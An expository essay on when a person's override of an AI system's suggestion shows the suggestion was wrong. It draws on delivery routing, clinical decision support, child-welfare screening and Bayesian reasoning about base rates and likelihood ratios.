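# When a human overriding an AI's suggestion is evidence the AI was wrong

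## What counts as an override, and what it might show

A person overrides an AI system when they see its suggestion, or are subject to something it is doing, and do something else. A courier overrides a navigation app by driving straight on when it shows a left turn. Doctors override when they dismiss a warning about a prescription, safety drivers when they take the wheel of an automated car, and programmers when they decline a proposed line of code. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) lists discretion, deviation and partial adherence as other names for this behaviour in research on how firms run their warehouses, shops and deliveries.

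A courier who goes straight on when the app says to turn left may know that roadworks have closed the street on the left. But the courier may also have missed the turn, or want a sandwich from the shop ahead, and the GPS trace looks the same in every case. *When to Match* (2026), a paper on the timing of matches in markets such as delivery, gives a range of reasons why drivers leave the computed route. A junction may let few cars turn left, a street may have restricted access, or traffic or weather may have changed. Drivers may also know the neighbourhood or prefer another way. If the app's operator counts every departure as an error, the app will adapt to irrelevant choices such as where the courier buys lunch, but an operator who counts none will miss useful information such as the road closure.

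### Forms of override

A person can reject a suggestion, modify it, ignore it, or take control from a system that is already acting. Similarly, *Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission text as of July 2026) requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to decide not to use it, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to step in or halt it with a stop button.

A modification is the most informative of these. In *Learning from Disagreement*, a proposal for training medical AI on clinicians' overrides, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that a doctor who keeps the recommended drug but halves the dose reveals a preference and also shows that the recommendation was nearly right, with too high a dose. Ignoring is the least informative, since the person may never have noticed the suggestion. Taking control differs from the rest in what happens if the person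 does nothing. The courier who does nothing about a suggested turn overrides it, because the van goes straight on, while a safety driver who does nothing in an automated car accepts the turn, because the car makes it.

Real responses don't always fit these categories. In the experiment behind *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians each chose treatment for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For three of the four, a computer model recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Seven clinicians ignored the model throughout, and in three of their 21 decisions they never mentioned the recommendation on the screen. Twelve, half the group, negotiated, for example by taking the advice on fluid but not on the vasopressor, or by agreeing with a drug but delaying it. A log that records only whether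 a recommendation was accepted or overridden can't properly describe these responses.

The same experiment helps to separate an override from plain disagreement. A clinician who never saw the suggestion cannot override it, however different the choice. Working without the model, the clinicians picked the treatment it would have recommended 33% of the time; with the recommendation in view, the figure rose only to about 42%. So two-thirds of the unaided decisions departed from the model, and nobody had rejected anything. (The researchers had picked cases in which the model differed from what clinicians had most often done in the past, so disagreement was bound to be common.)

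Seeing the recommendation also seems to have changed choices, though mostly not to what the model recommended. Agreement with the treatment that most senior physicians chose unaided fell from 63% to 50% when the model's recommendation was shown, but only six of the 36 aided decisions that departed from the senior physicians' choice fully matched the model. The sample is small and the differences were not statistically significant, but they are consistent with *TechDispatch Human Oversight* (2025), a European data-protection paper that lists "Automation does not influence human judgment" as a wrong assumption. A person who overrides a model has made that judgement after seeing its answer. A second opinion from a doctor who has not seen the answer is better evidence of what an expert would do unprompted, but it doesn't show that the expert considered the model's option and rejected it.

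People may also follow a suggestion they disagree with. In *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 food couriers and 23 customers in China. One courier said that couriers often stick to the default route even when they know a faster shortcut, because they vanish from the customer's map if the shortcut passes through an area without phone signal. Customers interpreted bends in the route on the map as detours or side jobs, while couriers attributed them to congestion. Anyone who relies only on these traces will miss that some couriers disagreed with the route they followed, and may suspect misconduct when a courier was avoiding traffic.

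### Three senses of "wrong"

An override can be evidence that a suggestion was wrong only if "wrong" has a settled meaning, and at least three meanings are in use. A suggestion can be wrong because it leads to a worse outcome than the alternative would have, because it fits badly with what the person wants, or because it breaks a rule.

Suppose the left turn would save the courier three minutes. Judged by delivery time, the app is right, even if the suggestion breaks an employer's rule against left turns across busy traffic. A courier who has been driving for nine hours may also gladly give up three minutes for a calmer road, although the turn would be better for the customer waiting for dinner. A suggestion can also follow the rules and suit the courier but be slow, as when a legal turn into the courier's favourite street ends in a traffic jam.

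UPS, the American parcel company, met this problem when it built ORION, the software that plans the order of its drivers' stops. In *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017), Holland, Levis and colleagues, all UPS staff, explain that the cheapest route could zigzag across a busy street or call for left turns, both of which raise the risk of accidents. The early routes also sent drivers to business customers near the end of the day, when those customers expected a pickup, and broke up the regular patterns that had let drivers avoid schools at closing time. After several months of tests, the team judged the routes unusable. The engineers then raised the algorithm's penalty for left turns and zigzags, and kept each stop near its usual place in the sequence. They report that the finished software's adjustments are, on average, better than the drivers' own. A driver who refused a left turn from the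 first version would have been following the company's safety practice, so that refusal would be stronger evidence of a software error than the same refusal with the later version.

Amazon's delivery routes raised a similar conflict between cost and safety on foot. Gurley reported in *Amazon's Cost-Saving Routing Algorithm Makes Drivers Walk Into Traffic* that the company merged several deliveries into one stop to save money, which could require drivers to cross the street several times. Amazon denied that its drivers frequently jaywalk across busy intersections. Amazon Flex now promises drivers, in its notice *How we improve routes to optimise your delivery experience* (2026), an app that suggests parking on the correct side of the street and reduces crossings "whenever possible".

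### Five causes, and what to do about each

A reward model is a learned function that scores actions by how well they serve what its developers think people want. It learns from pairs of options where somebody preferred one to the other, and developers then adjust the main system to favour actions with high scores. Every override can supply such a pair, since the system proposed one thing and a person who knows the work did another. Singh and colleagues roughly estimate that 50 clinicians would generate 500,000 to 750,000 recorded responses to recommendations in six months, as a by-product of ordinary work.

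However, they do not want the reward model to learn from all of those responses in the same way. They sort overrides by cause, and each cause calls for a different update. Most of their examples concern SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drug that guidelines recommend for heart failure.

| Cause | Example from Singh and colleagues | What the system should update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing context: the clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not | The patient admits to not taking a medicine, and the chart does not show it | Its description of the patient, to make room for the missing information |
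| Differing judgement: both have the same information, and the clinician disagrees | An experienced internist declines the drug because of a potassium reading of 5.6 | The reward model |
| Workflow: the clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | No time to counsel the patient at this visit | Nothing; developers drop the case from the preference data |
| Protocol: a rule of the institution takes precedence | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its description of the setting, to include the rule |
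| Lack of capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry the advice out | A nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on the drug refers to a cardiologist | Its estimate of this clinician's skill, and perhaps the help it offers |

The scheme also fits the junction fairly well. The courier might know about the roadworks, have the same traffic data as the app but think the main road is quicker, agree with the app but have a van loaded in a different order, work for a firm that bans the turn, or be new to the job and afraid of crossing four lanes. Only the difference in judgement bears directly on how the app scores routes. The roadworks also make the suggestion a bad one, but the scoring may have been sound given the data the app had, and the remedy is a better map. The beginner's fear is no evidence against the turn. A system that treated such refusals as evidence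 against its suggestions would gradually stop making correct but difficult recommendations, an effect that Singh and colleagues call suppression bias.

Singh and colleagues work at Altitude, a company that deploys a system of this kind. STAT News reported in *As more nurses deliver primary care* (2025) that Altitude had raised $5.4 million for technology to improve the skills of nurse practitioners, so the company has an obvious commercial use for a category called lack of capability. That does not make the category wrong, but the scheme grew out of a single deployment, and its authors had not validated it empirically when the paper appeared; they wrote that this work was "underway". Clinicians do not label their overrides by cause, so software has to infer the cause from a clinician's past behaviour, what colleagues did with the same advice, and any reason the clinician entered. The authors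 concede that the categories may overlap.

*An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, sorts override reasons into six groups: the advice does not apply to the patient, it comes at a bad time, its evidence is doubtful, its health effects are a concern, it conflicts with the patient's preferences, or it is impractical. The reasons came from 30 articles, with another 150 supplied by six organisations from their own software. Unlike Singh and colleagues' five causes, the taxonomy has a separate group for patient preferences. It has no group for a clinician's lack of skill, perhaps because few people would choose that reason from a menu. Boxwala and colleagues found no standard taxonomy in the field and describe the validation of their own as limited. They also had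 to add a separate entry for unexplained patient refusals, because existing tools so often record only that the patient refused.

### From an override to an error

The case for counting the courier's choice against the app needs four premises.

1. The person weighed this suggestion.
2. They pursued the goal by which others judge the system.
3. They had information or skill that the system lacked.
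4. They overrode because they expected an error, and were not just buying cheap insurance.

So the suggestion was probably wrong.

"Wrong" here means wrong relative to the goal in the second premise. If the employer judges the app by delivery time, an override by a courier who shares that goal can be evidence about delivery time, but it doesn't show whether the turn was safe or pleasant.

Any of the premises can fail. A courier who missed the turn while answering a call didn't weigh the app's suggestion, and neither did one who distrusts all navigation apps and would have driven on whatever the screen showed. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet review research on this blanket distrust, called algorithm aversion, alongside two other explanations for why people depart from a machine's advice: better information and conflicting goals.

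Packers in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, depart from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages, according to *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*. Some have private information, or local knowledge. They can see that an item folds or squashes, which the algorithm ignores, and they fit the order into a smaller box. Others use a larger box than the algorithm prescribed, possibly to save themselves effort, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, although this takes more time and money. Overall, the departures lengthened packing time. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) draws the same distinction for delivery drivers, who may change a route because they know the area or because the change suits their own constraints. These changes may use more fuel and time.

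An override made as insurance is harder to recognize from outside. Say the courier thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the left turn is blocked, which would mean a twenty-minute wait, and that driving on adds half a minute. The courier sensibly drives on, while believing that the left turn would most likely have been quicker.

The five causes match the premises fairly well. Missing context is a clear case of the system lacking information. A clinician who follows the clinic's protocol has put another goal first, and one who is short of time agreed with the recommendation and so expected no error. The nurse practitioner who refers the patient onward had less skill than the task required, which is the opposite of what the argument needs. One way to find out which case applies is to ask the person. According to Harvard D3's *UPS driving performance by optimizing driver behavior*, UPS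 asks drivers who leave the planned route to explain why, and uses answers such as traffic delays or construction to refine the routing. These answers may be false, since a driver who stopped for lunch can also answer "traffic".

A suggestion can still be wrong when one of the four conditions fails. For example, the app may tell a courier to turn left onto a closed street, and the courier, unaware of the closure, may drive on to buy a sandwich. The app made an error, but the override is not evidence of it. A courier who meets all four conditions can also be mistaken, so the weight of an override also depends on how often the app is wrong overall and how well couriers tell its bad turns from its good ones.

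## How strongly an override points to an error

Suppose a navigation app suggests 1,000 routes to couriers, and 200 of them are wrong, meaning another route would have been quicker. The couriers override 60% of the wrong suggestions (120) and 10% of the 800 right ones (80). So 120 of the 200 overrides, or 60%, point to a real error.

Behind this sum is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let W stand for a wrong suggestion, R for a right one and O for an override. The probability that a suggestion is wrong and a courier overrides it is P(W) × P(O | W), where P(O | W) is the share of wrong suggestions that couriers override. The probability that a suggestion is right and a courier overrides it anyway is P(R) × P(O | R). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an override marks an error:

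P(W | O) / P(R | O) = (P(W) / P(R)) × (P(O | W) / P(O | R))

P(W) / P(R) is the prior odds, which the base error rate sets here at 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. P(O | W) / P(O | R) is the likelihood ratio, here 60% divided by 10%, or 6. Multiplying 1/4 by 6 gives odds of 3 to 2 that the AI was wrong, which is the same 60%.

The likelihood ratio depends on how much more often people override wrong suggestions than right ones, not on how often they override overall. Couriers who override 6% of wrong suggestions and 1% of right ones also have a ratio of 6. Couriers who override 60% of both have a ratio of 1, so their overrides give no information about whether a suggestion was wrong.

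### As the system improves

Now suppose the app improves, but the couriers still override 60% of its wrong suggestions and 10% of its right ones.

| Base error rate | Overrides of wrong suggestions, per 1,000 | Overrides of right suggestions, per 1,000 | Chance that an override marks an error | Chance that an accepted suggestion is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 60% | 10% |
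| 5% | 30 | 95 | 24% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | about 6% | 0.4% |

An override multiplies the odds of an error by six in every row, but when the base error rate is 1%, those odds are so low to begin with that the suggestion was still probably right. The couriers are as perceptive as before, but the app now makes so few mistakes that they override more correct suggestions than wrong ones. The override rate falls only from 20% to 10.5%, while the error rate falls from 20% to 1%. In the bottom row, an operator who mistook the override rate for the error rate would think the app makes about ten times as many errors as it does.

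If only 1% of the AI's suggestions are wrong, an override is more likely right than wrong only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 99. Couriers who still caught 60% of the errors would have to override less than about 0.6% of the good suggestions.

The ratio probably won't stay at 6 either. It will fall if engineers first remove the errors that anyone could spot, because the remaining ones will be harder to catch, but it may rise if the remaining errors are mostly road closures that only the courier can see. An operator who measured the ratio two versions ago has to measure it again.

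Physicists have already seen the effect of a low base error rate. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each contributed by an expert who also supplied a solution. The researchers first thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong. When they checked with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and after the corrections all the disputed answers proved right. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

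The experts solved the problems independently rather than overriding Astra, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose 6% of the original solutions contained a mistake. An agent that errs on 2% of problems, as Astra did, would then be wrong in only about a quarter of its mismatches with the experts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model that failed 23 of the 50 problems, would be wrong in about 93% of its mismatches with the same solutions. Astra's one real failure came on a problem that asked for an equation behind a given curve. Chandra and colleagues point out that the person who set the problem had information that the agent lacked. A courier's override also deserves the most weight when the courier has information that the AI lacks.

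A larger audit had a similar result. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine 250 questions from four test sets on which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, appeared to fail at every attempt. The physicists attributed 12 of these failures to the model. In 95 cases, the grading software had rejected a correct answer, for instance because the model wrote the same expression in a different algebraic form. In the other 143, the question or its reference solution was defective. Those 143 cases don't show that the model was right, because some of the questions had no definite answer. The physicists also reviewed only rejected answers in these four sets, so they couldn't find wrong answers that the graders had accepted.

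### What an acceptance shows

Couriers who override 60% of wrong suggestions accept the other 40%, and they accept 90% of the right ones. The likelihood ratio for an acceptance is therefore 40/90, or about 0.44. If 20% of all suggestions are wrong, an acceptance lowers the chance of an error to 10%.

Automation bias makes acceptances less informative. Suppose the couriers check only half of the suggestions and accept the rest unchecked. They override 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The ratio is still 6, so an override is as strong a sign of an error as before. But of every 1,000 suggestions they accept 900, and 140 of those are wrong. That is nearly 16%, compared with a base rate of 20%. If they check only one suggestion in ten, about 19% of accepted suggestions are wrong, and the operator learns almost nothing from an acceptance.

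Blanket distrust has the opposite effect. Couriers who reject half of all suggestions unread and judge the rest as carefully as before override 80% of the wrong suggestions and 55% of the right ones, and the chance that an override marks an error drops from 60% to about 27%. Their acceptances are as informative as before, because they accept only suggestions they have checked. So operators should discount acceptances if they know that people tend to click "accept", and overrides if they know that people resent the software.

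### Ten overrides with one cause

With a base error rate of 5%, a single override with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the chance of an error to 24%. If a second courier independently overrides the same turn, the operator can multiply the odds by 6 again, which raises the chance to about 65%. A third independent override raises it to 92%, and ten make an error almost certain.

The multiplication is valid only if the couriers act independently, given whether the turn is good or bad. Suppose somebody posts in the couriers' group chat that the street is closed, and all ten drive on because of the message. Together, their overrides are then no stronger evidence than the message itself, and its strength depends on how much more often such messages circulate when a street is closed than when it is open. If that ratio is 6, the chance of an error after ten overrides is still 24%. If all ten drive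 on because their firm bans left turns, their overrides are no evidence about travel time. One courier who drove into the street and had to turn back would be better evidence than all ten of these overrides.

Clinicians who trained together can share a habit in the same way, so their matching responses are weaker evidence for software like that of Singh and colleagues.

A person and an AI can also share evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a decision-maker and an AI that each draw on parts of a common pool of information. They measure overlap as the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. A physician may not realise that a recommendation already takes the key test results into account and may count those results twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. In the model, when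 overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, this double-counting does more harm than the AI's extra information does good, and people decide better without the AI. Shared evidence also makes an acceptance poor confirmation that the AI was right. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, the physician and the AI will agree on the wrong treatment.

This is theory, but there is evidence for the behaviour it assumes. Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors studied radiologists with access to AI predictions, in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists did not account for the correlation between the AI's predictions and their own information, and they gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. A radiologist who underweights the AI's information will sometimes override a correct prediction without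 having any information the AI lacked.

### When equals disagree

Philosophers have debated a simpler version of the problem, in which two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) imagines two friends who watch a horse race. One becomes confident that Horse A won, the other that Horse B did. According to Elga's "equal weight view", each should now think the other is as likely to be right as they are.

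Elga's main argument is that denying this would have an absurd consequence. If each friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after a long series of races each could conclude, without ever looking up a result, that the other had made most of the mistakes and was therefore the worse judge.

The extra weight view, a rival to equal weight, lets people favour their own judgement somewhat because it is theirs. Under another rival, the right-reasons view, which Elga takes from Thomas Kelly, whoever assessed the evidence correctly may keep their conclusion and the other person should give way. Kelly has also objected that under equal weight the original evidence no longer counts, only the fact that two people hold two opinions. Wilson, in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, accepts that Elga's framework is Bayesian but argues that it has two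 unfortunate consequences, which concern the order in which a person learns of a disagreement and other evidence.

David Christensen, whose work Elga builds on, supplied a case that seems to count against the equal weight view. Two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. Elga agrees that the friend who got $28 needn't drop to 50% confidence. In his refined version of the view, people should ask how likely they would have thought they were to be right, before working through the question, if they were to disagree in these circumstances. The circumstances include how insane the other answer looks, and might include hot weather if one friend is known to think badly in the heat.

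The right-reasons view doesn't much help the operator of a navigation app, who is trying to find out which side reasoned correctly. Elga's version is more useful. He counts two people as peers if each is equally likely to be mistaken when they disagree, and an operator with track records can count how often each side was wrong. Once those records are available, much of the dispute no longer matters in practice. Couriers with a likelihood ratio of 6 are superior to an app that is wrong 20% of the time, because they are right in 60% of disagreements. They would be its peers if the app were wrong about 14% of the time, and its inferiors if it were wrong 5% of the time. The operator should also keep separate counts for different circumstances, such as the ninth hour of a shift or a district full of roadworks.

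An operator who assumes that the app was right each time a courier overrode it, and then cites the overrides as proof that couriers are unreliable, makes the mistake Elga describes in the horse-race argument. Assuming that the couriers were right is the same mistake. A log of overrides is therefore not enough to estimate the likelihood ratio, and someone has to establish independently of the overrides which suggestions were wrong.

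### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made such a check possible. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to "screen in" for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool labelled the case a mandatory screen-in, but a worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

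The fault made some database queries return zeros instead of the real values, so some of the scores workers saw differed from those the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 referrals. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

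Workers screened in 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of the cases that carried it by mistake. They therefore overrode 34% of all the labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. Since the 34% includes the mistaken labels, the override rate for correct labels must have been a little lower, and the likelihood ratio somewhat higher than 43/34, or about 1.3. Workers did distinguish mistaken labels from correct ones to some extent, and they had to go to a supervisor to override a label, but the ratio is far below 6. With a ratio of 1.3 and a base error rate of 20%, an override raises the chance of an error only to about 25%.

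The workers responded more strongly to scores that were too low than to scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others, a ratio of about 2. A middling score isn't a specific recommendation, so these decisions are overrides only in a loose sense. When the correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high produced no such clear pattern except in the top bracket.

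The visits that followed provide some evidence that the workers were right. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they investigated in the underestimated group, compared with 15% for the other families with displayed scores of 11 to 15. The comparison leaves out families whose calls the workers had screened out, because nobody visited them.

The workers were paying attention to the tool, so their overrides didn't look wise merely because they ignored it. After the tool was introduced, the screen-in rate for cases whose correct score warranted the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at around 45%.

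De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. The workers heard the call, could look up the records that the score should have been based on, and had learned the job before the score was introduced. Even workers who did not notice that a number was wrong could succeed by judging the case partly on information the fault had not affected. The episode was a favourable test of the premise that the person has information the system lacks, because the fault removed data from the tool but left it available to the workers. If the records themselves had been wrong, the workers would have had only the call to check the score against.

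The study was also retrospective, and a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model would have calculated with the proper inputs. The corrected score could still be too high or too low for the danger a child faced.

### Averaging where correction is needed

People with local knowledge can also use it badly. Elga gives an example of using it well. A weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that someone has been secretly seeding the clouds. The cloud-seeder should work out what she would predict if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her. By the same reasoning, a shop manager who knows of a promotion that the forecasting software does not account for should add the promotion's effect to the software's forecast. The manager should usually leave the forecast unchanged for products they know nothing special about.

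Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people average the algorithm's prediction with their own, giving the algorithm the same weight every time, whether or not they know something it doesn't. The authors call this naïve advice-weighting.

Suppose the manager always gives the software's forecast a weight of 70% and their own 30%. The software forecasts sales of 100 units for a product, and the manager, who knows about the promotion, correctly expects 150. The weighted average is 115, which is much too low because the manager followed the software too closely. For another product the software again forecasts 100, and the manager has only a hunch that sales will be 80. The weighted average is 94, so here the manager didn't follow the software closely enough, because the hunch wasn't based on any information.

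In an online experiment by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, participants could see an algorithm's predictions while they predicted demand for 20 products. The researchers found the bias they had expected, and it increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In another experiment, telling participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it worked, reduced error by 25%. In a further experiment, the researchers tried to stop participants from averaging, so that they would depart from the algorithm only based on their private information, and this reduced error by 34%.

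Constant weighting distorts the evidence in both directions. The manager's 94 is logged as an override although the forecast needed no correction, and such entries pull the likelihood ratio towards 1. The 115 does reflect an error, but it raises the forecast by only 15 units when it was 50 too low. The second experiment suggests that telling people what the system already takes into account is a fairly easy remedy. A courier who knows that the app has live traffic data but no information about roadworks has a reason to override it at a closed street, and less reason to override it because of a traffic jam.

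## Drivers who leave the recommended route

A navigation app may have a map of every street in a city, with average speeds for each hour, and still send a courier into a street where the courier can see a removal van blocking the way. The courier has local knowledge, which is information about the particular situation that a person has and the system lacks. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) called such information "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". He was arguing against central economic planning. A planning board has to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, even where the difference matters for a specific decision. Hayek thought that this kind of knowledge gives nearly everyone some advantage over everyone else, but that it does little good unless the people who have it also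 get to decide.

Hayek argued that the "man on the spot" cannot decide from his immediate surroundings alone, because his decision has to fit into a larger pattern that he doesn't see. A courier knows more than the app about the street they are on, but probably less about the best order for the 30 remaining deliveries, which depends on the travel times between all of them. So a courier who avoids one street is more likely to know something the app doesn't than one who rearranges the whole round.

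The psychologist Paul Meehl supplied the standard example of a justified override. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, so the observer should ignore the formula. Meehl was still skeptical of overrides in general. When he reviewed the research in 1954, about 20 studies had compared statistical formulas with clinicians' informal judgement, and the formula did at least as well in every one. The clinicians had all the data that went into the formula, and in several studies they had more.

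Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust later accepted that a clinician who detects a rare fact may beat the formula, according to CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on research papers. But clinicians who were free to depart from the formula "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", and were more accurate overall when they simply followed it. Suppose the formula says that 1,000 people will go to the cinema and is wrong about ten, all of whom have broken legs. An observer who spots all ten, but also wrongly predicts that 50 tired-looking people will stay home, makes 50 mistakes instead of ten.

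A closed street is a broken leg, but a hunch about traffic usually isn't.

### What Google learned from 110 million trips

The best evidence that drivers know things about particular streets comes from Google. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how a team at the company worked out from the routes people drove how much they seemed to want to avoid each stretch of road. Inferring preferences from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.

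The team represented the world's roads as a network of about 200 million road segments joined by turns. Each segment's starting weight was its predicted travel time plus penalties that engineers had set by hand for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For each recorded trip, the algorithm found the route with the lowest total weight between the same start and destination, and compared it with the route the driver took. It then lowered the weights of the segments the driver had used and raised the weights of those that only the predicted route had used. After 110 million training trips, the lowest-weight routes resembled what people drove much more closely than before.

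The model rated each road segment partly on general features, such as speed limit, surface and road type. Its largest version also had a separate adjustment for every segment, about 360 million in all. These adjustments can reflect local knowledge, because drivers may favour or avoid a street for a reason that nothing in the map explains.

In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private property because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. The wrong label gave the road a high penalty, and the alternative was a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the gated road anyway, and the model learned an adjustment large enough to cancel the error. All four conditions for treating an override as evidence seem to hold here, including that the drivers could see something the map data did not record, the open gate.

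The main results are harder to interpret. Route accuracy is the share of trips for which the model's route exactly matched the one the person drove. The learned costs raised it by 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, compared with travel time plus the hand-set penalties. For cars worldwide, accuracy rose from about 43% to about 50%. The fastest route by predicted time matched only 39% of trips.

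None of these figures measures time saved. A model scores as well for reproducing a driver's slow but familiar way home as for reproducing a shortcut. The fastest-route baseline minimises predicted travel time, so the learned routes can be quicker only where the predictions or the map are wrong, as in Nottingham. The paper doesn't estimate how often that happens.

The trips also came from people with navigation switched on, and presumably many of them followed the suggested route. The training data therefore mix acceptances with overrides, and some of what the model learned from drivers may be advice the drivers had taken from an app. The researchers removed noisy and poor routes but acknowledge that the model will still learn some preferences that people don't have.

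Separate models trained for each region predicted routes less well in other regions. Drivers' choices therefore depend strongly on the region, although regional habits would produce the same result as regional knowledge.

### Amazon's contest to imitate its drivers

The Google trips each had one destination. A delivery driver also has to choose the order in which to visit about 150 addresses, and the case for trusting the driver over the recommendation is weaker for that choice.

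Amazon says its drivers often depart from the routes its software computes, and that they know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where to park and which stops go well together. In 2021 the company and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a contest to capture this knowledge. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) explains that entrants received 6,112 routes that Amazon drivers had driven in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. They then had to predict, as closely as possible, the order in which experienced drivers had made the stops on another 3,072 routes.

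The score compared the proposed order of stops with the driver's and accounted for travel times between stops, according to *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023). A perfect copy of the driver's order scored zero. The organisers also graded each training route on driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) counts 2,718 high-quality routes, 3,292 medium and 102 low, so fewer than half earned the top grade. The test set contained only high-quality routes.

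*Amazon Zone Sticker*, by the winning team, JPT Optimization, measures the trade-off in making a route resemble a driver's. It covers 1,107 high-quality routes on which the driver delivered every package. Amazon divides each route into about 20 small zones, with roughly seven stops in each.

| Order of stops | Average travel time | Score (0 = identical to the driver's order) |
| --- | --- | --- |
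| Fastest possible | 181 minutes | 0.070 |
| Fastest order that finishes each zone before starting the next | 187 minutes | 0.049 |
| Fastest order that also takes the zones in the driver's sequence | 195 minutes | 0.005 |
| The driver's own | 204 minutes | 0 |

The closer a route came to the driver's, the longer it took, and the drivers' own routes took 23 minutes longer than the fastest possible ones. But the drivers' routes make packages easier to find. JPT Optimization infers from photographs and packing lists that the packages for one zone travel in one bag. A driver who finishes a zone before moving on always knows where to look for the next package, and can fold up each empty bag and put it out of the way. The fastest route switches zones whenever that saves a few seconds of driving, so the driver has to dig through several bags.

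The times in the table cover only the driving. With about 140 stops on a round, the drivers' order would make up for the 23 extra minutes of driving if it saved ten seconds per stop in finding packages, parking or walking to the door. That seems quite possible, but the contest data aren't enough to confirm it. The bags explain only part of the extra driving time. Keeping the zones together accounts for about six minutes, the sequence in which drivers took the zones adds about eight, and their choices about individual stops add nearly nine.

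Mesa, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences*, object that a contest of this kind leaves out cost, delivery companies' main concern. For one of the Amazon rounds, their solver found a 172-minute route that also kept the zones together, while the original took 177 minutes. They grant that the longer route might be safer or easier to drive. They propose computing several routes that balance cost against resemblance to the original, such as a 174.5-minute route for the same round, and letting a manager choose.

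Overrides are also hard to study from these routes because the published data contain the order in which drivers visited the stops but not the order Amazon's software had proposed. A winning entry may therefore have succeeded partly by copying Amazon's own plans where drivers had followed them.

### Shanghai couriers and the nearest stop

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, make the most detailed case that couriers leave good routes out of habit. They used six months of records from Cainiao, a large Chinese delivery company, covering 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai. They trained a model on these records to predict travel times between stops, then computed the fastest order for each round and compared it with the order the courier followed. Long rounds took too much computing, so the final analysis covers 54,390 rounds of three to 19 stops.

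The courier chose the next stop in the computed order only 47% of the time. The rate was 65% with two packages left, when choosing at random would have given 50%, and below 30% with 14 or more left.

To find out what couriers were choosing instead, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul fitted a choice model. It gives every remaining stop j a score V(j), a weighted sum of the stop's features, and turns the scores into probabilities:

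P(courier goes to j) = exp(V(j)) / sum of exp(V(k)) over all remaining stops k

The features were the distance to the stop, the predicted time to reach it, whether it came next in the computed order, whether it lay on the outer edge of the remaining delivery area, and whether it was to the left. The weights are those that make the couriers' recorded choices most probable. Other things being equal, couriers were 1.65 times as likely to choose a stop if it came next in the computed order. But distance had by far the largest weight, about four times that of travel time. If the computed stop was more than 37% farther away than another, in both distance and time, couriers were more likely to choose the other. They also preferred stops on the edge of the area, which shrink the territory still to cover.

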